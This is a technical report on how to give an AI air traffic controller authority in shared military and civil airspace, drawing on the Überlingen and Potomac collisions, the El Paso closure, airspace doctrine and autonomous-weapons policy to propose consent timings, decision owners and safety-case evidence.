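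A control centre in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. One controller was handling all the traffic there because his colleague had gone to rest, which managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work on the radar system had disabled the visual conflict alert, but the controller didn't know this and nothing on his screen indicated it. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus to another airport from a second workstation, on a different radio frequency, and tried seven times to reach that airport on a faulty phone line. A controller in Karlsruhe received a conflict alert 128 seconds before the collision but couldn't get through to Zurich by phone.

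Both aircraft carried TCAS, an onboard collision-avoidance system (regulators call this type ACAS) that detects other aircraft by their transponders. TCAS first warns of nearby traffic, then issues a "resolution advisory", an order to climb or descend. The two units exchange data so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
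| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down. TCAS orders it to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and starts down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't hear it |
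| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev crew had been discussing the other aircraft for more than 90 seconds before the first warning. When TCAS issued the instruction to climb, a copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed it out. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the controls, and the descent stopped getting steeper. Then the controller repeated his order, and the pilot pushed forward again. The BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

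The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls because his copilot had gone to the lavatory. He followed the TCAS order to descend, and BFU concluded that the crew reacted correctly. He couldn't report the descent immediately because the controller was using the frequency. When the crew reported it 23 seconds after the order, the controller had already seen the Tupolev descending, assumed that he had solved the problem and turned his attention back to the Airbus.

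The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either order could have prevented the collision by itself. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by impact, so if the Boeing had stayed level, it would have passed about that far above. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended.

### Which order prevails

The Tupolev's manual banned manoeuvres against a TCAS order, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "back-up" to air traffic control. BFU concluded that the rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. However, Britain's aviation regulator said in a reminder after the accident that all advisory material called for the same actions and that TCAS should prevail (UK CAA, 2002). That may have been true of the guidance British pilots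 used, but BFU had examined the documents the Tupolev crew was likely to know.

Three months after the collision, the BFU asked for a clear international rule. ICAO tells pilots to follow a TCAS order even if it conflicts with an air traffic control instruction. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British version of the European rule, requires pilots to obey immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and it forbids them from ever manoeuvring the opposite way. After a pilot reports a TCAS order, the human controller may not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

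Under the rule, the human controller also stops being responsible for separating the aircraft from others that its manoeuvre directly affects. The controller becomes responsible again once they acknowledge that the crew has gone back to its clearance, or once the crew acknowledges a new one.

Regulators have also narrowed the exceptions. The UK CAA's 2002 reminder let pilots disregard a TCAS instruction if they could see the other aircraft and judged that they didn't need to maneuver. ICAO warns that the aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered the instruction. EASA later found that crews could still interpret some manuals as letting them rely on what they saw instead of TCAS, although the European rule requires an immediate response in all weather.

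TCAS has priority over the controller because its data is fresher and more accurate than the controller's radar, as FlightGlobal reported from a safety bulletin, and because the other aircraft is receiving the matching order. Überlingen is therefore not proof that machines should overrule people in general. An AI controller on the ground has neither of TCAS's advantages, so its instructions should rank below TCAS, just as a human controller's do.

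For mixed traffic, a workable order of precedence would be:

1. Warnings of a stall, windshear or the ground, which ICAO already ranks above TCAS
2. TCAS orders
3. The human controller's instructions
4. The AI controller's instructions

Every pilot, drone operator and launcher crew should know this list, and none of their manuals should contain a different one. If a human controller starts instructing an aircraft, the AI controller should stop sending it instructions until the human hands the aircraft back. Otherwise, a crew could get two orders from the same control centre.

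The AI controller also has to know when TCAS has given a crew an order. The Boeing's crew reported their order 23 seconds after receiving it. In that time, software that sends an instruction every 5 seconds could have sent four instructions that the crew had to ignore. The BFU recommended that aircraft transmit TCAS orders to the ground automatically, and an AI controller should receive these transmissions from aircraft that can send them.

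Telling a pilot to change altitude in the last minute before a possible collision is risky because TCAS may order the opposite. At Überlingen, TCAS issued its orders 7 seconds after the controller began speaking, before he had finished. Learmount describes another case, in which a controller told a Boeing 767 to "climb immediately" just before TCAS ordered it to descend. The Boeing passed an Airbus 400 feet away vertically and half a kilometre away horizontally. When both aircraft carry TCAS and a TCAS order is likely, the AI controller should use turns, because a turn can't directly contradict an order to climb or descend.

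TCAS can't detect shells or reserved volumes, however. The two aircraft at Überlingen each descended about 1,100 feet in the last 36 seconds before they collided. A helicopter that obeyed a similar order could descend into artillery fire 1,000 feet below its corridor, so planners need to leave more vertical room than the normal minimum. The pilot still has the final responsibility, because under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* no rule relieves the pilot in command of taking whatever action will best avoid a collision.

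### How long human consent takes

The Überlingen recordings also give real times for most of the steps between an alert and a safe gap:

| Step | Seconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The conflict appears on the display | 8 | The longest gap between en-route radar updates that BFU recommended |
| A person understands it and decides | 9 | The Tupolev crew, from the TCAS order to the renewed push on the controls |
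| The human controller transmits the instruction | 8 | The first order from Zurich |
| The pilot starts to respond | 2 | The Boeing's captain |
| The aircraft moves 1,000 feet vertically | 46 | The Boeing took 12 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, the rate assumed after that |
| Total | 73 | |

This is close to a best case, because the Tupolev crew already knew about the other aircraft and the Boeing's captain was responding to an alarm in his own cockpit. A human controller who is busy with something else will need longer. A real project should time its own staff during normal work and plan for the slow responses, since a time budget based on the average would be too short about half the time.

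The missing visual alert would have appeared in Zurich about 150 seconds before the collision. BFU calculated that the controller had to order a normal descent at least 103 seconds before the collision to keep the required separation. That would have left him about 47 seconds to see the alert, decide and start speaking. If software had shown him a correct solution when the alert appeared, letting it act after he consented could have worked, but only if he had been looking at the right screen.

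A system that acts unless vetoed would have sent a correct instruction even while the controller was dealing with the Airbus, but it would also have sent a wrong one. Whether to use such a system therefore depends on whether a distracted controller or a bad instruction is more likely, and on which would do more harm.

### When a veto is real

Based on the times above, a person needs 17 seconds to see and judge a proposed change. If the AI controller acts after 10 seconds, a person with the power to veto the change won't have time to use it.

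Blocking the instruction is also not enough, because the conflict is still there. The human controller needs another 9 seconds to choose an alternative and 56 to have it transmitted and flown. In total, a proposal has to appear at least 82 seconds before the loss of separation. If it appears later, the controller can block the software's solution but doesn't have time to replace it with another 1,000-foot change.

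Heavy traffic can also make a veto meaningless. Reviewing six proposals a minute, at 9 seconds each, would take 54 seconds of every minute and leave the human controller almost no time to look at the rest of the traffic. If the software produces more proposals than a person can check, it should group related changes or ask for review only of those that could do harm.

The number of controllers on duty matters as much as the display. After Überlingen, the BFU recommended that Zurich keep at least two controllers on active duty at all times. If a manager took an AI controller as a reason to return to one human controller at night, when traffic is light, a phone fault or a delayed arrival could again occupy the only person who can consent or veto.

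### Whether people catch bad advice

*Intent at Hypersonic Velocity* (Chierici, 2025) describes DASH, a US Air Force wargame in which officers from allied countries fought a simulated conflict twice, once with traditional methods and once with AI software that suggested targets, new tasks for aircraft and supply movements. With the software, they dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many workable solutions in the same time. Overall output reportedly rose sevenfold with no loss of quality. The officers checked and selected every option themselves.

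The speed results are encouraging, but Chierici gives neither the number of officers nor the order of the two runs, so practice may account for some of the gain. The Air Force found error rates "on par with human error", but those rates combine the software's mistakes with the officers' success in catching them. Whoever approves the system needs the two measured separately, because an operator who accepts everything the software proposes will appear to perform well as long as the software is right.

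A human controller might accept a bad solution because it looks normal, or reject a good one because it is unfamiliar. Chierici warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice without checking it, but also reports that some officers in the wargame hesitated over suggestions that seemed counterintuitive.

**Advice in the controller's own style.** Matching advice to a controller's usual way of working should reduce that hesitation. Agent Mallard, the British planner described earlier, uses strategies taken from expert controllers partly for this reason. But controllers may also check familiar advice less carefully. A fair test would give each participant correct and incorrect advice in both familiar and unfamiliar styles. If the familiar style raises acceptance of correct and incorrect advice equally, it has made participants more compliant but no better at judging the advice.

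**Explanations.** An explanation has to fit into the few seconds available, and it can mislead if its data is old. When the Zurich controller repeated his order to descend, he told the Tupolev crew that there was traffic at 36,000 feet, to their right. The Boeing was on their left and was already descending. BFU found that the controller's information reinforced the crew's belief that descending was correct. An AI controller should therefore show the age of the data behind each explanation, along with something the person can check independently, such as the predicted closest distance on a separate radar feed.

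The Zurich controller's screen showed no alert, and he could only take that to mean there was no conflict. BFU recommended that alert systems indicate clearly when they are unavailable. An AI controller needs to do the same, and tests should include conflicts that the software misses without warning.

People surveyed by EASA worried that human abilities would degrade if AI took over tasks, according to Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation*. The survey reports opinions and doesn't measure skill, but the concern is plausible. A human controller who resolves 20 conflicts a shift would resolve only one every five shifts if software took over 99% of them. The Tupolev crew had never practised TCAS orders in a simulator because its simulators lacked the equipment. One accident can't show how much that lack of practice mattered, but it is a good reason to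 schedule regular sessions without the AI controller and record the results.

Measuring how often people accept wrong advice takes a large test. If testers plant 60 errors and participants reject all of them, the testers can be 95% confident that participants accept fewer than about 5% of errors. But people who see an error in one of every ten suggestions will start looking for them. At a more realistic rate of one in 200, the test needs 12,000 suggestions, or 300 shifts at 40 suggestions per shift. Simulators can present suggestions faster than they arrive in real shifts, although a concentrated test won't reproduce the boredom of a quiet night.

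### Whether hypersonic speed forces delegation

The argument for delegating decisions to the AI is that people may not have time to make them. Chierici argues that a hypersonic missile leaves decision-makers almost no chance to verify the threat, which creates pressure to let software detect and track it, and even decide whether to fire. A Mach 5 vehicle at an altitude of 30 km covers about 110 km in the 73 seconds budgeted for human consent. If radar first detects it 100 km away, it arrives before the person's instruction takes effect.

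The opposing view is that people can make the decision earlier. Chierici wants people to keep tight control over when autonomous weapons are switched on, and a commander can make that decision hours before any missile appears. The same approach works for air traffic. In the morning, a person can approve a plan that applies if a fast-moving track crosses a certain line. The plan closes a block of airspace and sends each aircraft inside it to a named holding area. The software then only has to detect the crossing and carry out the plan.

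For friendly hypersonic flights, the second view is clearly right. Other traffic has to move before launch anyway, so the person decides whether to launch and usually has time to make that decision.

Incoming missiles are harder because friendly forces don't choose when they arrive. Advance approval is also given for a type of situation, before the actual one is known. A holding area that was empty in the morning may be under an artillery battery's line of fire by the afternoon. The AI controller should therefore keep checking the approved plan against current traffic, alert the human controller when the plan is no longer safe, and let the approval expire after about an hour.

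Short warning times are a reasonable argument for letting software clear airspace under an approved plan, but a much weaker one for letting it fire a weapon. Clearing airspace on a false alarm wastes fuel and time, and moving many aircraft at once carries some risk, as the Starship closures showed. Firing on a false alarm can destroy a friendly aircraft.

### An authority table

The table below combines these arguments. Its rows show the time left before a loss of separation. The time limits are illustrative and are rounded up from the airliner budget above.

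| Time left | The change costs only time or fuel | The change exposes a crew to another danger | The decision is to fire a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 minutes | AI controller acts unless vetoed within 2 minutes | Human controller must consent | A person must consent |
| 90 seconds to 10 minutes | AI controller acts unless vetoed within 20 seconds | Human controller must consent | A person must consent, and the weapon stays on hold until then |
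| Under 90 seconds | AI controller acts without review, within tested limits | AI controller uses a fallback that a person approved in advance | AI controller may hold fire but never release it |
| TCAS order in progress | Pilots follow TCAS, and the AI controller sends them nothing | The same | AI controller holds any fire that could reach the aircraft |

Holding fire can be dangerous, since a defensive missile may be the only protection against an incoming one. The commander has to decide beforehand which weapons the AI controller may keep from firing and for how long.

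In the missile example from the start of this report, the helicopters are 100 seconds from the launch column. They need about 40 seconds to receive an instruction and turn away, so their boundary between the second and third rows is about 66 seconds instead of 90. A detour would keep them within range of enemy fire for longer, so the human controller has to consent to it. If no answer comes within 34 seconds, the AI controller uses the approved fallback, in which the helicopters stay on course and the missile waits until they have left the column. That could take until 185 seconds.

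## Dividing authority between armed services, civil agencies and allies

The authority table shows when a person must consent but doesn't identify that person. A missile launch may need agreement from an Army commander, an Air Force control agency, a civil control centre and an allied government, each with power over only part of the decision. An AI controller has to send every request to someone who can grant it. It also needs a safe default for when nobody answers or two authorities disagree.

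### Who controls the air in a joint operation

Under US doctrine, the joint force commander, who commands all the services taking part in an operation, approves the procedures for controlling its airspace, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-52*. The commander also appoints an airspace control authority, usually the head of the air component, who is responsible for the airspace control system.

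The airspace control authority writes an airspace control plan, which sets out procedures for the whole operation, and the joint force commander approves it. The authority also writes an airspace control order, which applies the plan for a fixed period. The order establishes routes and blocks of airspace and sets the times they take effect for every unit, according to a guide on DVIDS, the US military's media service. The authority also has to fit the system to the host country's published flight rules, according to the US Air Force's *Control Below the Coordinating Altitude*.

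The order relies on airspace coordinating measures such as corridors and closed blocks. An earlier edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's joint doctrine also covers separate measures for artillery, ground manoeuvre and air defence. A launch column would normally be a "restricted operations zone", a volume reserved for one activity. Artillery measures cover where guns may fire and whose permission they need. An AI controller that loads only the airspace measures could find the column empty but have no data on whether anyone may fire through it.

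Most changes happen too fast for a senior commander to approve each one, so the airspace control authority delegates. It may delegate only to units it has recognised as part of the system. Over an Army division, that unit is typically the Joint Air-Ground Integration Center, the cell in this report's first example. The center usually controls the air up to a "coordinating altitude", and another agency controls the air above. A missile crosses that boundary within seconds of launch, so both agencies must clear its path beforehand.

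Authority is delegated to units, not software, so an AI controller can act only for the unit that runs it, inside that unit's airspace and until the delegation ends. The controller should store the boundaries and expiry time of each delegation and stop sending instructions under it when it expires.

Doctrine also describes two methods of control. Under positive control, an agency identifies, tracks and directs each aircraft electronically. Under procedural control, crews follow published routes, heights and times. The U.S. Air Force considers procedural control normally less efficient than positive control, but effective in light traffic and where positive control has no coverage. An AI controller that uses live tracks to separate aircraft needs a procedural plan to fall back on, and crews need to have that plan before they lose contact.

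*Airspace Control* (2023), the services' shared manual from ALSSA, expands on the joint doctrine but has restricted distribution. A developer will need access to it before writing the software's rules, because public summaries omit the detailed procedures.

NATO uses much the same structure, with an airspace control authority, a plan and an order. Its doctrine, *AJP-3.3.5*, covers coordination between military and civilian airspace users and sets out the roles of the units that control airspace. The main difference is that NATO's members are separate states, each of which keeps sovereignty over its own airspace and can record reservations to the doctrine. Two allied units working under one order may therefore follow different rules, and the published list of reservations may be incomplete. An AI controller should store each country's limits as separate settings, and an officer from that country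 should confirm them before an operation.

### Four different powers

"Approval" can mean any of four things, and a person who holds one of these powers may not hold the others.

| Power | Usual holder | What it does not include |
|---|---|---|
| Routing a flight | The control agency responsible for that airspace | Overriding a pilot who must turn to avoid danger |
| Closing airspace | The airspace control authority or its delegate, or the FAA in US civil airspace | Permission to fire through the closed volume |
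| Firing a weapon | The commander who controls the weapon, within the rules of engagement | Moving other people's aircraft |
| Accepting risk | A named official who answers for the people exposed | Accepting risk for people outside that official's responsibility |

Risk acceptance is the easiest of the four to overlook because it often happens by default. If a drone has not confirmed that it has left the launch column and the crew fires anyway, someone has accepted the risk of hitting it, even if no one recorded it. The launcher's commander has a strong interest in firing on time, so is a poor choice to accept risk on behalf of a civil helicopter crew. The AI controller should show the remaining risk and the name of the person who can accept it, and should never treat a lack of response as acceptance.

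### When the military takes over separation

In US civil airspace, FAA controllers normally separate military aircraft under their control in the same way as airliners. The armed services can take over separation between their own participating aircraft under MARSA ("military assumes responsibility for separation of aircraft"). Aerial refuelling requires this because a fighter has to fly within metres of the tanker, much closer than any civil separation minimum allows. The military decides when to use MARSA, and FAA controllers can neither invoke nor refuse it. They still have to keep all other controlled traffic away from the refuelling aircraft.

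The handover therefore applies to pairs of aircraft, not to a volume of air. Suppose a sector contains a tanker, two fighters and two airliners, which form ten pairs. The military is responsible for the three pairs among its own aircraft, and the FAA for the other seven. An AI controller needs to record who is responsible for each pair, because labeling the tanker "military" would hide its conflicts with the airliners.

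While a restricted area over a range is active, its military user decides who may enter. When the user hands the area back, FAA controllers can route ordinary traffic through it. In a war abroad, control may shift between civil and military agencies several times as the operation develops. At each change, each side could believe that the other is keeping aircraft apart. The side handing over control should stay responsible until the other acknowledges the handover, and the AI controller should alert both if no acknowledgement arrives.

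A pilot can also take over responsibility by reporting the other aircraft in sight and agreeing to avoid it. This procedure, called visual separation, failed over Washington in January 2025.

### The Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), a summary by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents. The board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), puts much of the blame on decisions the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Army had made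 long before the collision.

The FAA had placed a helicopter route along the river close to the approach to runway 33, with no procedure to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart where their paths met. It did not review the route regularly, although its rules required it to. Air traffic staff had repeatedly raised concerns, and several sources of data showed the risk of a collision.

**Altitude.** Helicopters on that stretch had to stay at or below 200 feet. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed wrongly believed this limit kept them clear of airliners. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, so a helicopter flying at the limit would have passed less than 80 feet below the jet, too little to absorb ordinary altimeter error. About four minutes before the collision, one Black Hawk pilot said they were at 300 feet and the other said 400. The Army had not made sure its pilots knew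 how far off their altimeters could be.

One controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes. Almost two minutes before the collision, he told the Black Hawk crew about the jet circling to runway 33. The jet was 6.5 nautical miles away and was one of five aeroplanes approaching in the dark. The helicopter's radio lost the word "circling", which would have told the crew that the jet was about to leave the line of traffic and cross their route. The instructor pilot reported the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller agreed. The NTSB concluded that the crew had not positively identified the jet.

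A conflict alert reached the controller 26 seconds before impact. Six seconds later, he asked whether the helicopter crew could see the jet, then told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter pilots pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds during this instruction, which blocked most of it. The helicopter's instructor pilot again asked for visual separation, and the controller again agreed, 15 seconds before the collision. He gave neither crew a safety alert. The jet's crew could not hear the helicopter's replies because helicopters and aeroplanes used different frequencies.

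An AI controller could treat a report of "traffic in sight" as unconfirmed until the crew gives a direction that matches only the right aircraft. It should also keep predicting both aircraft's paths after the pilot takes responsibility, because waiting for the alert would leave little time. In the consent budget from the previous section, a person who sees a conflict needs 19 of the 26 seconds to decide, speak and get a response, which leaves 7 for the aircraft to move. Letting the software send the instruction would save some of that time, but not if the message went over the same poor radio link.

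The Black Hawk was not broadcasting its position through ADS-B. The Army was not required to broadcast on that flight, but the transponder was on, and incorrect settings had disabled the broadcasts. The NTSB found that the broadcasts would not have improved the information available to the controller or to the jet's crew, whose aircraft couldn't receive them.

Receiving such broadcasts could have helped more. The helicopter crew carried tablets that could have warned them of the jet 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets on these low routes, and their helmets could not play the tablets' audio alerts. The jet's TCAS gave a traffic warning about 20 seconds before impact, but no order to climb or descend, because the jet was too low for the system to issue one. In simulations of the accident, a newer collision-avoidance system with a lower altitude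 limit reduced the risk of collision by more than 90%. The safety of such orders that close to the ground still has to be tested, as the NTSB recommended.

The Army had evidence that helicopters regularly exceeded the route's altitude limits, and the FAA had evidence of close encounters, but they did not effectively combine or analyse their data. An agency that approves an AI controller for shared airspace should require military and civil organisations to have joint access to the controller's conflict records, since each may otherwise see only part of a recurring problem.

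On 14 March 2025, three days after an urgent NTSB recommendation, the FAA removed the dangerous stretch of that helicopter route from its charts. It also barred use of runway 33 and three other runway directions during certain helicopter operations. The NTSB judged that these steps went further than it had asked. Work on a replacement route was still under way that spring.

The NTSB's final report added 50 recommendations, including cockpit displays of nearby traffic with audible alerts, better conflict alerts for controllers and a way to detect blocked radio calls. The NTSB can't force anyone to adopt them. Until the agencies do, an AI controller has to be designed for airspace where some military aircraft neither broadcast their position nor receive the positions of other aircraft.

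### The El Paso closure

In Washington, civil and military authorities did too little about a known danger. A year later, the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, apparently because it could not settle a dispute with the Pentagon over a laser.

Late on 10 February 2026, the FAA closed the airspace within 10 nautical miles of a navigation beacon at El Paso, from the surface to 18,000 feet. According to DroneXL (2026), the order was meant to last 10 days, authorised deadly force and grounded even medical evacuation flights. The FAA lifted it after about eight hours.

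The Trump administration blamed the El Paso airspace closure on Mexican drug cartels' drones. An official told Semafor that drones had crossed the border and the Pentagon had disabled them, then agreed with the FAA that the airspace was safe (*Confusion surrounds sudden El Paso airspace closure*, 2026). Veronica Escobar, who represents the area in Congress, doubted this account, according to OPB's *The airspace around El Paso is open again* (2026).

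Anonymous officials described a dispute over a high-energy laser for shooting down drones. Sources told DW that the FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the laser's risks to air traffic on 20 February, but the Army went ahead without the FAA's approval. A congressional source told NPR that the Pentagon had deployed counter-drone technology before the FAA finished its safety assessment.

These accounts also differ from each other. Lee and Boak (2026), in *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure*, attributed the closure to plans for a laser test, while an Associated Press account in Fortune (2026) said it was unclear whether anyone had used the laser. A day later, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection, the civilian border agency, use the laser earlier that week. ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El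 Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) cited two sources who said the agency's parent department had shot down an object, which one of them said was a balloon, near Fort Bliss days before the closure.

| Point | Status in the February 2026 reporting |
|---|---|
| The FAA announced a 10-day closure and lifted it within hours | Agreed |
| The laser was the reason for the closure | Several anonymous sources say so; the administration blamed cartel drones |
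| The border agency fired the laser | Anonymous sources say so |
| The target was a drone | Disputed; one source says a balloon |
| The FAA had approved the laser's use | Anonymous sources say it had not |

If the anonymous accounts are right, the Pentagon could provide the laser weapon but not reroute flights, and the FAA had no power to stop the weapon's use. The FAA instead closed more than 1,000 square kilometres of airspace, although a laser beam is narrow and the operator chooses when to fire it. A shared schedule of firing times and directions might have allowed a much smaller closure.

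An AI controller should require each counter-drone weapon to report whether it is active, what area it can reach and how long it will stay active. If the reports stop, the software should treat the weapon as still active and alert the human controller to keep traffic clear of it. A failed link can therefore disrupt traffic, so the weapon's operator should also provide a telephone contact who can confirm that the weapon is safe.

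The Pentagon has since tried to speed up approvals for counter-drone weapons. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces an announcement of a memo that directs officials to treat delay as an operational risk. Every obstacle to approval must have an owner, a timeline and a way to escalate. After 30 days without a decision, the requester notifies the Secretary's office. Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* reported on 10 November that the Pentagon had issued a corrected version of what appears to be the same memo.

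Naming an owner and a deadline is sensible, and both could have helped in the El Paso dispute. But the announcement does not mention the FAA, and it says the memo leaves the rules for operational use unchanged. Faster approval inside the Pentagon could even lead to more such disputes if the FAA's safety assessments take as long as before.

### Whether the autonomous weapons directive applies

A US military AI controller may also have to meet Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) appears to be the current public text. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator action. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected.

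The policy excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it seems not to cover software that clears airspace but selects no target. The Army's RAMS, as publicly described, would probably qualify for that exclusion because it gives staff a plan and they decide whether to fire.

The answer changes if the AI controller triggers the launch. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that automate "timing of when to fire", as long as an operator selects the target. If a guided missile launches automatically as soon as the controller reports clear air, the controller determines when it fires. The Pentagon's dictionary also defines a weapon system broadly, to include the related equipment that weapons need. A developer would therefore have a weak argument that the controller is separate from the weapon system if the missile can't launch without the controller's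 signal.

| What the AI controller does | Likely position under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Shows staff a clear launch time | Outside, because it is not a weapon system |
| Clears air for ordinary shells | Outside, because the directive also excludes unguided munitions |
| Triggers a guided missile at a target that a person selected | Inside, as part of a semi-autonomous weapon system, with no senior review |
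| Selects an unidentified aircraft and fires at it | Inside, with senior approval before development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies |

The exemptions from senior review include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed platforms against sudden attacks, as long as they target only equipment. Semi-autonomous systems are also exempt, but they still need rigorous testing, a legal review and controls that trained operators can understand.

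The directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. A missile that hits a friendly helicopter because software wrongly reported that the airspace was clear arguably fits that description. But the directive's testing rules probably don't apply to software that only advises. An approver should still require equivalent tests, since the helicopter crew faces the same danger whether or not the rules apply.

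The rules may soon change. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the date of the latest update. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to be public.

CSIS discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That could bring airspace clearance within the policy even when software only advises. Just Security published a more cautious argument that the existing definitions need tightening, not an overhaul. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* argues for building human control into the systems themselves. Developers of an AI controller can do this now by giving the software a signal that can hold a launch but none that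 can start one. That design should remain acceptable under either definition.

### One launch, four users

In a hypothetical case, a US-led force is operating in an allied country that has given it control of a block of airspace but still manages civil flights there. At 11:50, an Army crew asks to launch a guided missile at noon. The missile needs a column of airspace 4 km across, from the ground to above 25,000 feet. A civil medical helicopter, an Air Force tanker and a civil survey drone are due to fly through that column.

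The helicopter is 32.4 km short of the column and flying at 60 metres per second. It should be inside the column from 11:59 until just after noon, but if it is 10% slow it won't leave until 12:01:14. The approved ranking gives medical flights priority over launches that aren't protecting troops under attack, so the launch moves to 12:02. The target may leave at 12:04, which limits any further delay.

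The new time creates a conflict with the tanker. At noon the tanker would have been 18 km short of the column, but at 12:02 it would be only 2 km beyond the far side, with no allowance for error. It is refuelling a fighter and can bank only 15 degrees, so at 200 metres per second it needs 15.2 km to turn away. It would fly another 5.4 km in the 27 seconds that people need to see the conflict, decide, speak and respond. That process must therefore start by 11:59:47.

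The drone is in the middle of the column and flies at 15 metres per second, so it needs 133 seconds to leave. Its operator may need another 30 seconds to react, which means the warning must arrive by 11:59:17. The drone must also fly out away from the helicopter's path. The deadlines below allow some extra time.

| Decision | Owner | What the AI controller may do | Deadline | If a link fails | Record |
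|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the four users | Joint force commander, with the host government for civil flights | Apply the ranking but not change it | Before the operation | Keep the last signed ranking | Version, signatures and loading times |
| Delay the launch | Launcher's commander | Propose 12:02 | 11:54 | Hold the launch | Both times and the reason |
| Close the column to all but the helicopter | Air-ground cell below the coordinating altitude, and the Air Force agency above it | Draft the closure, and publish it once both consent | 11:56 | No closure and no launch | Boundaries, times and both consents |
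| Move the drone | Host civil aviation authority, through the operator | Send the warning | 11:58 | Drone flies a preset route out; launch waits until a sensor confirms it | Warning, reply and last position |
| Turn the tanker | Air Force control agency | Send the turn after consent | 11:59 | Hold the launch until the tanker has passed | Instruction, readback and age of the track |
| Let the helicopter cross | Host civil controller; the pilot has the final say | Monitor it, and propose changes only to the civil controller | 11:58 | Treat its whole route as occupied and hold the launch | Entry and exit times |
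| Accept any remaining risk | Named commander for military crews; host authority for civilians | Show the risk but never accept it | 12:01:30 | No acceptance and no launch | Risk shown, name and time |
| Fire | Launcher's commander | Hold the launch but never start it | 12:02 to 12:04 | Permission expires | Order, launch time and any hold |
| Reopen the column | The cell and the agency that closed it | Propose reopening once a sensor confirms that the missile has gone | 12:06 | Keep it closed and telephone both owners | Evidence and reopening time |

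Most failures in this case stop the launch, which is right when the launch can be delayed but wrong when the missile is needed to defend troops under attack. The commander therefore needs a second table for that situation, with its own ranking and its own official to accept the risk. Staff should switch tables by a recorded order, not by marking a single request urgent.

Decision owners can also disagree. If the cell wants the helicopter to turn back but the host's civil controller tells it to continue, the civil controller's instruction stands because that controller owns the decision. The AI controller delays the launch while the cell appeals to the official both sides named in advance. The crew should not receive both instructions, because conflicting instructions contributed to the Überlingen collision.

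The record should include both what the controller sent and what each crew received. In Washington, the tower's recording contained the word "circling" but the helicopter's did not, so a log kept only at the tower would have shown a complete warning.

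## Verifying the AI controller before it handles traffic

An official who accepts the remaining risk of a launch needs to know roughly how large it is. The evidence has to come from proofs, simulations and limited trials, because nobody can measure the risk by letting an untested AI controller handle live traffic. Each source covers only part of the risk, and much of the work is connecting them.

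### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the earlier launch example, software had to predict whether two helicopters would be inside a column of air when a missile went up. A safety case for that one function would need at least these claims (the figures are illustrative):

| Link | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
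| Hazards | The worst error is reporting the column clear with a helicopter inside | Accident records, and workshops with crews and human controllers |
| Requirements | The software never reports the column clear if a helicopter could be inside at any speed within 10% of the prediction | A review that matches every hazard to a requirement |
| Operating limits | At most 20 aircraft, helicopters at 40 to 70 metres per second, position reports no more than 10 seconds old | Traffic and radar records from the area of use |
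| Data | Training and test data cover that whole range, including reports that drop out | A count of examples in each part of the range |
| Model | The predicted speed is within 10% of the true speed | Tests on data kept out of training, and proofs where possible |
| Software | The installed program gives the same answers as the tested model | A comparison of outputs on the actual computer |
| Human procedures | The crew never fires without a current clearance | Timed exercises with the unit's own staff |
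| Residual risk | A drone that no sensor detects may be in the column | An estimate of how often this happens, signed by the named official |

Each claim relies on those above it. If the unit's radar turns out to deliver reports 30 seconds old, tests that used reports 10 seconds old no longer apply. The developers then have to fix the radar or repeat the work from the data onwards.

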